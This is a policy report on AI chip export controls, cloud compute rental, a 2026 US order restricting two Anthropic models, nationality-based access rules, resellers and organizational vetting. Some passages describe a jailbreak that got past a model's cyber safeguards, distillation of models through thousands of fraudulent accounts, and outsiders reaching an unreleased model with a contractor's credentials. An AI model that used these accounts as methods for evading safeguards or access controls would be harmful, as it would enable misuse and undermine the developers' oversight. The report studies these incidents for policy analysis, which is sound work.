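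Several of these alleged schemes began with a purchase in the United States, the most trusted country. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reviews four cases in which American suppliers made a legal first sale and the chips were diverted later. Prosecutors also allege diversion from Taiwan, which the Diffusion Rule had placed in Tier 1. They charged nine people there in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers entered China. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore makes the Los Angeles route harder, but a front company in Tampa could still use the exemption for buyers with American headquarters.

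### Renting chips across a border

A company can rent computing power without taking possession of the chips. It sends its data and code to a data center, in Malaysia for example, trains its model there and downloads it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could therefore use thousands of them abroad, as long as it was not on a US sanctions list and did not have a prohibited purpose.

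The rental market is far larger than the smuggling market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent worldwide. That is nearly 14 times Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, which excludes rented chips. Chinese companies use only some of the chips available for rent.

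The US government first tried to control the renting of computing power by attaching conditions to particular sales. Since January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required companies applying to sell H200-class chips to China to list remote users who are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The November rule goes much further by setting a limit of about 760 H100s' worth of computing power for companies from excluded countries. It applies to suppliers who know that a data center will exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count together toward the limit, which still applies if an operator takes on customers from excluded countries after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served these customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,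 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand.

The limit still allows smaller rentals at unconnected data centers. These are poor substitutes for a large cluster for training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rentals are much better suited to running a finished model for customers. So the rule probably slows the training of Chinese models more than their use.

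### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The November rule relies on BIS's power to require a licence for the export, re-export or transfer abroad of chips. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these, so the rule seems not to cover it. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate the renting itself. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The definition includes reckless and negligent access, while the November rule depends on what the supplier knows.

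Under the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could issue licences for remote access and punish violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Officials would first have to determine that use of the item could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Act would also put the policy on firmer legal ground. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's November claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable".

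The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. In June, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, had proposed attaching its text to a larger House bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

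### Location checks, inspections and customer vetting

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without extracting the key and answering from another machine.

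Such a check could have revealed Megaspeed's missing chips within days, if they really had left. It would also produce false alarms, because chips go silent when they break or sit in storage. But the base rate of smuggling is much higher than that of misuse by individual users. Epoch's median estimate implies that about 3% of the world's AI computing power was smuggled. If every smuggled chip went silent and 3% of the others did so for innocent reasons, about half of the silent chips would be smuggled.

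The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks. Chip makers would have to protect the keys, and someone would have to run trusted servers near every large data center. Honest buyers may worry that a chip that reports its location could also be disabled from abroad, giving them a reason to buy elsewhere. The checks also wouldn't detect a company in Beijing renting a chip in Malaysia.

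Inspectors can find missing or fake machines, even when the chips are too old to support location checks. The Super Micro allegations suggest that inspectors need to switch on a random sample of machines and read the chips' identities electronically, rather than just count boxes. Even then, a visit proves only where the machines were that day. Each visit also requires staff, travel and the host government's consent, and the Action Fund argues that BIS already lacks the resources to stop smuggling. Inspections therefore make most sense for the biggest buyers. Two cases dominate Epoch's list, which is encouraging for this approach, though large schemes may simply be easier to discover.

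Vetting by cloud providers is the only measure that addresses chip rental. A provider can check who owns a customer and how much computing power it uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented chips without such checks. The checks would miss a customer whose real owner stays hidden, and they do nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Honest customers also face paperwork, because a provider has to learn where every customer is headquartered to know whether excluded companies' combined use exceeds the limit.

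The November rule imposes an extra cost on non-American providers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that data centers in Thailand could become more expensive and that their exemption could give American cloud companies there an advantage.

### Whether leakage defeats the tiers

One argument that the tiers have failed is the amount of computing power smuggled into China. Epoch's median estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. It is also 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a typical Tier 2 country import through ordinary licences over three years. If the top of Epoch's range is right, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled. Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. After the United States restricted the H20, a weaker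 chip that Nvidia had designed for China, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, according to the *Financial Times*.

The other reading is that the controls work by making chips more expensive and slower to get. Epoch's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power even with the smuggled chips. Prices also suggest that chips are scarce. One dealer resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, another resold about $50 million for $103 million, and Epoch puts the usual markup at 50% to 100%. If chips flowed in freely, competition between dealers should push the markup down towards the cost and risk of smuggling them. Domestic chips do not make up the shortfall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would have produced about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, even if it had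 made twice as many chips as the highest public estimate.

For China's AI industry as a whole, the second reading fits the evidence better. A company with a fixed budget gets half as many chips when the price doubles, and the total supply stays well below what Chinese companies would buy in an open market. But the tiers have probably not stopped a rich and determined Chinese developer from assembling enough chips, at home or through rentals, to train a frontier model. The November rule may change that for rentals, but it is too recent to judge.

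Small leaks matter more for misuse, which the tiers were never well suited to prevent. Epoch's list includes a college student who moved six older chips, and a few chips can run many open-weight models.

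## Restricting model users by nationality, ownership and location

Chip rules restrict which companies can buy or rent hardware. In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to users of hosted models, and for 18 days it barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models. AI companies already refused customers in some countries under their own rules, and since 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are based there.

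### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

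On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition also includes organizations incorporated outside the United States. About 96% of people live outside the United States, so the order covered nearly everyone.

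Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. The provision that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) that officials feared such users would deploy the models. But the order applied equally to every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian programmer. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

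*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said that what the jailbreak made available was comparable to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the prompts had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It found that every other model it later tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order stopped Chinese intelligence officers from getting a demonstration that a Chinese model could have given them.

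A ban by nationality was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving its American customers, American criminals could have kept using the technique. The order makes more sense as a way to pressure the company with a legal tool that Commerce already had. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort.

### Why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone

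The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Account holders typically provide an email address, a phone number and a payment card, none of which establishes citizenship.

Passport checks on account holders would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach a model indirectly, through company tools, automated agents and other software that passes requests on. An American bank might give its programmers a coding assistant that calls Fable 5 through one corporate account. Anthropic could not tell which requests came from a programmer with an Indian passport, and the bank's software might not record that.

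So Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that evening. The shutdown blocked every malicious user and every legitimate one, so its sensitivity and false positive rate were both 100%. Customers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

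The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them. The order was meant to reduce the danger from these models, and it therefore interrupted an ally's work on measuring that danger.

### The withdrawal on June 30

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and withdrew the whole order four days later. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said he withdrew it because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.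 Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it restored access on July 1.

None of Anthropic's commitments concerns nationality, and foreign users regained access on the same terms as Americans. By the end of June, the government was addressing the danger through safeguards and reporting, which would have been just as relevant if every user had been American.

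### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law gave the Commerce Department power over Anthropic only if the company was exporting something when a foreigner used its model. Rozenshtein considers three things that could count as the export: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law fits model weights best, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But the weights stay on the host's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

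A model's answers are sent to the customer, and export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build controlled hacking software might therefore be covered, which would support a control on particular dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce instead required a licence for whole models, and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone to build.

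Commerce needed the deemed-export rule to restrict access itself inside the United States. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who hands a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported it to India. Whether the rule covers the use of a model depends on what counts as a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

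Commerce could reply that enough answers do reveal the technology. In distillation, a developer copies part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. Since object code is excluded despite the chance of reconstruction, the chance of distillation seems a weak reason to treat a model's answers as a release.

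This comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. Distillation also does happen, as Anthropic's evidence shows, but the laboratories that do it send very large numbers of prompts. One question from a Canadian programmer reveals next to nothing about how Fable 5 works, so the distillation argument would at most justify limits on bulk use.

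BIS's earlier opinions also count against the order. Mayer Brown reports that the industry has relied on three of them, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The 2009 and 2014 opinions allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. All three were still on BIS's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which it would hardly have needed if BIS already had power over remote access.

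Other laws are no better suited to these restrictions. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control listing the technical features that make a model a concern, which would apply to every developer. The June order applied to only one developer, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

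Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the case ended without a ruling.

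Lutnick's withdrawal letter does not settle the matter either. As quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence is "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the models, which implies that one had been. The legal arguments against the order look stronger than those for it. But a company that receives such an order on a Friday evening has to comply first, and this dispute ended before a judge could consider it.

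### The companies' country and ownership rules

Developers publish lists of the countries where they offer their services and refuse customers elsewhere. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI also bans ChatGPT use in China.

Restricting access by country alone leaves a gap, because a company in Shanghai can open an account in the name of its Singapore subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this gap on paper by barring any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic reasoned that a government such as China's can legally compel its companies to share data or help its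 intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want.

Indirect ownership can be hard to judge. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company only 36% of the Dutch firm, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both steps. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as the 50% ownership threshold, so it probably excludes the Dutch firm. A Chinese investor with 49% of the shares and a veto over major decisions would be harder to classify.

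### Citizenship, residence, connection and ownership

A user's citizenship, home, connection location and owner often point to the same country. When they don't, the June order and Anthropic's own rules give very different results. The table applies both as written, ignoring that Anthropic had to block access for everyone.

| User | June 12 order | Anthropic's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, in Boston | Allowed | Allowed |
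| Chinese student on a visa, in Boston | Barred | Allowed |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto | Barred | Allowed |
| US citizen living in Shanghai | Unclear | Barred |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Allowed, except for its foreign staff | Barred |

The American in Shanghai is an unclear case because the order also covered sending the models out of the country. The most important case is the Delaware subsidiary in the last row. The Chinese government could direct it more easily than any of the other four users, but the definition of a foreign national does not include it because it is an American corporation.

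Each trait also needs a different check:

- **Citizenship** takes a passport or an equivalent document. A driving licence usually doesn't show it, and someone with two passports can choose which to present. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. That can establish who a person is without settling their nationality.
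- **Residence** is usually inferred from a phone number, a payment card and a billing address. These show where someone has a bank account or a phone contract, which may not be where they live.
- **Place of connection** comes from the network address attached to each request. The check is automatic and costs almost nothing, but the address belongs to the last machine that forwarded the request.
- **Ownership** requires company registers, shareholder records or the customer's own declaration. It is the slowest check, and it fails if the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, stays hidden.

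Location data can be misleading even in aggregate. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Qian hints that many of the users counted there were actually in China, although a rich city with many technology companies would probably rank high anyway.

### Resellers

People in China who want an American model can buy access from resellers, who forward each request through accounts registered abroad. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly and take payment in yuan. The size of the trade is uncertain, because *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a lower figure in its summary than in its title, at more than 10,800 servers. Even the lower figure is too large for a provider to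 deal with by closing a few accounts.

Prices suggest that the location rules do little to make access scarce. Smuggled chips sell in China at a markup, but access to Claude sells there for as little as 10% of Anthropic's official price. Qian attributes the discount to shared subscriptions, fraud and possibly the resale of customers' conversations.

The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and they get a worse product. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 such services and found that many secretly substituted other models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, versus about 84% through Google's official service. The reseller can also read and keep everything a customer sends.

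Those stored conversations may help the companies that the rules are supposed to stop. Qian could not verify how widely resellers sell them, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have bought transcripts from resellers to train their own models. Anthropic's ban on ordinary Chinese programmers sends some of them to resellers who collect the data that its competitors want.

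### Distillation through false accounts

The best-documented evasion is by Chinese AI laboratories that distil American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three of them of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resold accounts had more than 20,000 running at once. In June, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further attacks from seven laboratories since February.

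| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | more than 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, later count | 151 million | September 2026 |

The last figure, from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), is five times the June figure. It presumably covers a longer period or accounts that Anthropic identified later, so the two should not be added together.

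These totals are large, but each account's share is small. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter lasted 45 days and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many. A provider looking at one account at a time could see little difference from an ordinary customer's, unless it could establish where the user really was.

Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations because it competes with these laboratories and campaigns for stricter export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind its counts. It says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the attributions. Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and Google described attempts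 to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security. In September three US agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names six companies and concludes that distillation is at the core of their development strategy. The agencies have an interest in the rivalry too, but three competing developers and the government are unlikely to have all invented the practice.

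How much the laboratories gained is less certain. The agencies report that distillation significantly shortens development and cuts its cost, but the counts alone can't show this, because the value of an exchange depends on what the laboratory asked and how it used the answer. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total. The counts also can't show how well Anthropic's location checks work, since they cover only the accounts it caught.

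Ordinary location and ownership rules failed to keep out the companies they were aimed at. Anthropic did better with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organizations. As of September, it had seen no distillation attempts against either model.

### What nationality reveals about one person

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users from a listed country is malicious, compared with 1 in 100,000 elsewhere. A user from the listed country is then ten times as likely to be malicious as a user from another country. But if a provider bars everyone from the listed country, 9,999 of every 10,000 people it bars are innocent.

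The ban also misses most of the malicious users if only a small share of the service's customers come from the listed country. Suppose the service has 10 million users, and 500,000 of them come from that country. Of those 500,000, 50 are malicious, and there are another 95 malicious users among the remaining 9.5 million. The ban catches 50 of the 145, a sensitivity of 34%, and excludes 499,950 harmless people. If half of the 50 then buy access through a reseller while the harmless users obey the rule, the sensitivity falls to 17%, and the provider excludes about 20,000 harmless people for each malicious user it stops.

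A ban on all foreigners, like the June order, is even worse at separating malicious users from legitimate ones. If three-quarters of a service's legitimate users are foreign, the likelihood ratio of being foreign cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, even if every malicious user is foreign. Knowing that a user is foreign therefore raises the odds that they are malicious by at most a third.

Nobody has published the real rates. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's September report, for which staff examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served military or other harmful purposes.

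### Slowing a rival

These figures matter less if the aim is to keep a capability from a rival state. An honest engineer with a clean record at a Chinese company may still have to hand over data when the government demands it. The company's headquarters and ownership are direct evidence of that risk because they show which government can give it orders.

A country can slow a competitor's AI industry without identifying malicious individuals. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that its developers are looking for ways around it. Developers who can copy abilities from American models, a practice called distillation, need less computing power, so a rule against distillation protects the export controls.

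Distillers are also much more common among laboratories than among individual users. Anthropic and the US agencies have accused at least seven Chinese developers by name. If a provider excluded 20 Chinese laboratories and seven of them would have distilled its models, 35% of those excluded would be distillers, compared with 0.01% in the example of individual users. The other 13 could fairly complain, but they are companies that can build or buy another model.

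This is a good argument for excluding companies by ownership. It does not apply to a student or programmer of the same nationality who neither runs a laboratory nor has the computing power to train a frontier model. The argument also depends on enforcement, which has been weak so far.

### Dissidents, immigrants, foreign staff and allies

A citizenship rule treats people who have left a country as if they still represented its government. Under the June order, a Chinese dissident in Berlin would have lost access to Fable 5 along with the officials they fled, and so would an Iranian doctoral student in Boston, who may wait many years for permanent residence. Location rules spare both but shut out people still living under those governments, while state institutes in the same countries get access through false accounts. The people shut out include critics who might want a foreign model because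 domestic ones censor political questions.

Such rules also hurt employers. Frontier laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein expects a lasting rule of this kind to make it very hard for American companies to recruit them. That would weaken the lead the rule is supposed to protect. Customers were affected too, including Legion, an American company that could not let its own Canadian programmers use a product it had paid for.

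Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI. A European hospital or ministry that fears losing access has a reason to choose a model it can download and run itself, because Washington can't switch it off. For now, the best such models are Chinese.

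## Vetting organizations

A developer can tell from a company's headquarters and owners which government can give it orders. But to judge whether the company does honest work and can keep a dangerous tool away from thieves and employees who would misuse it, the developer has to examine the company itself, as BIS planned to do with data center operators that wanted to buy chips in bulk.

### What a vetter checks

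An organization first has to prove that it exists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer cyber requests. Applicant organizations must supply their legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying for them needs a government photo ID.

A careful vetter then identifies the applicant's beneficial owners and checks their names and the company's against sanctions lists, where governments name people and organizations that companies may not deal with.

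The vetter may also ask who depends on the applicant. The operator of a power grid or a payment network has a stronger claim to early help than a company whose failure would affect few people.

An approved organization's security matters because anyone who breaks in gets its access too. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires applicants to attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, replace access keys at least every seven days, work on devices they control, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic mostly takes their word for this, though its software enforces a few of these rules.

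Applicants for the higher tiers also have to show that they do the work they describe. A penetration-testing firm can cite recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without that credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

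Finally, the organization takes responsibility for its staff. A company's in-house red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. The company can then give access only to members of that team. Anthropic sorts applicants into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
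| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

### Which checks predict misuse

Criminals can register companies, so a registration number barely changes the odds that an applicant is malicious. It is mainly useful if something goes wrong, because the developer then has a company to sue and investigators have an address to visit. Identifying the beneficial owner does more to make someone answerable, because investigators still have the owner's name if the owner abandons the company.

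A match on a sanctions list is strong evidence against an applicant, unless the applicant only shares a name with someone on the list. Finding no match is weak evidence in the applicant's favor, since a front company set up last month will not be on any list yet. The check has high precision and low sensitivity, in terms of the earlier measures.

An organization's role in critical infrastructure indicates how much good access would do. It is weaker evidence that the staff can be trusted, since employees of a water company are probably about as honest as other people. But verifying the role does exclude some impostors. Anthropic asks infrastructure operators applying for Red Team Access to provide their listing in an official register of their sector, and a front company would struggle to get listed.

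Good security makes theft and leaks less likely, but it isn't evidence of what the organization itself intends. Background checks can find past convictions, but they miss employees who have never been caught or who later turn against their employer.

A record of real security work is probably the best predictor of whether an organization is legitimate, because faking one takes a lot of time and skill. But requiring a record also excludes honest newcomers. Suppose 1,000 firms apply and 10 are fronts for criminals. If the requirement admits 60% of the honest firms and one of the fronts, fronts fall from 1% of applicants to about 0.2% of those admitted, but 396 honest firms are refused.

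These numbers are invented, because no developer seems to have published how often vetted organizations misuse its models. The closest evidence is Anthropic's report that it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models by September. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other checks work, because the ownership rules already excluded the Chinese laboratories known for distillation.

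### The shell-company experiment

The best field evidence on company checks comes from outside AI. Firms in most countries will set up a company for a customer, and international standards require them to identify that customer. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms did so. They posed as customers who wanted to keep their ownership confidential and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied whether the customer appeared harmless or looked like a corrupt official or a terrorist financier.

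In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. A fraudster would need about two replies, on average, to find a firm that did not ask for proper identification. If the replies were independent, the chance of finding at least one such firm in four replies would be 1 − 0.52⁴, or 93%.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This weakens the case for a developer to treat an American registration as reassuring. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the supposed customer offered extra money to avoid the rules, far fewer firms asked for certified documents.

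The experiment is more than a decade old. It measured replies to emails, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. An AI developer can also ask a company its own questions instead of relying on the firm that incorporated it. But if the developer checks only that a registration is genuine, it will miss whatever that firm missed. The front company in the Tampa chip case, a property business that had never completed a deal, would have passed such a check. A year's trading history and a client reference are harder to buy than a registered company.

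### Project Glasswing, from 50 organizations to open applications

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected defenders access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon and wanted the owners of important software to fix it before then.

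The 11 named partners included three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom) and two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other four were Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic added more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. So it selected them mainly for the harm they could prevent, though large, well-known companies also have a lot to lose from a scandal.

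On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet security requirements before getting access.

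All 11 partners named in April had their headquarters in the United States. The June group came from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic declined to name its members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the group included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

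Without a list of members, outsiders can't tell exactly which countries Anthropic left out. If the new members came from 20 countries, more than 170 had none. Anthropic's general rules already excluded companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For organizations from other countries, an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusal that include an organization's legal environment, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. These concerns are sensible, but they bring nationality back into the vetting, and a software company in Kenya, for example, can't tell from them whether its country counts against it.

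Countries without a member still benefit when a member repairs software they use. Anthropic extended this indirect help in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses the model to search a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never prompt the model, so a malicious one has much less opportunity to steer it towards an attack. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

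In October, Anthropic opened the three tiers to applicants, and each tier now includes Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series. Organizations with a suitable account can apply for any tier, and individual security researchers can apply for Defense Access. Life scientists can apply through a separate program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model is no longer limited to a few hundred chosen organizations, but what it will do for a user depends on the tier.

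The original selection still matters because Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access without reviewing them again for current models. New applicants to that tier must show what work they cannot do with Red Team Access, then wait for Anthropic to review them with the US government.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group backed up its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

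Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The damage may therefore have been small, though mainly because of how the group chose to use the model. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's own cybersecurity agency.

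The leak shows that vetting a company is not enough if its contractors can also log in. The contractor involved worked for Anthropic, not for a Glasswing member, so the leak is not evidence that Anthropic chose its members badly. Anthropic had strong reasons to protect this model and presumably knew its own suppliers better than it could know those of a bank or a water company.

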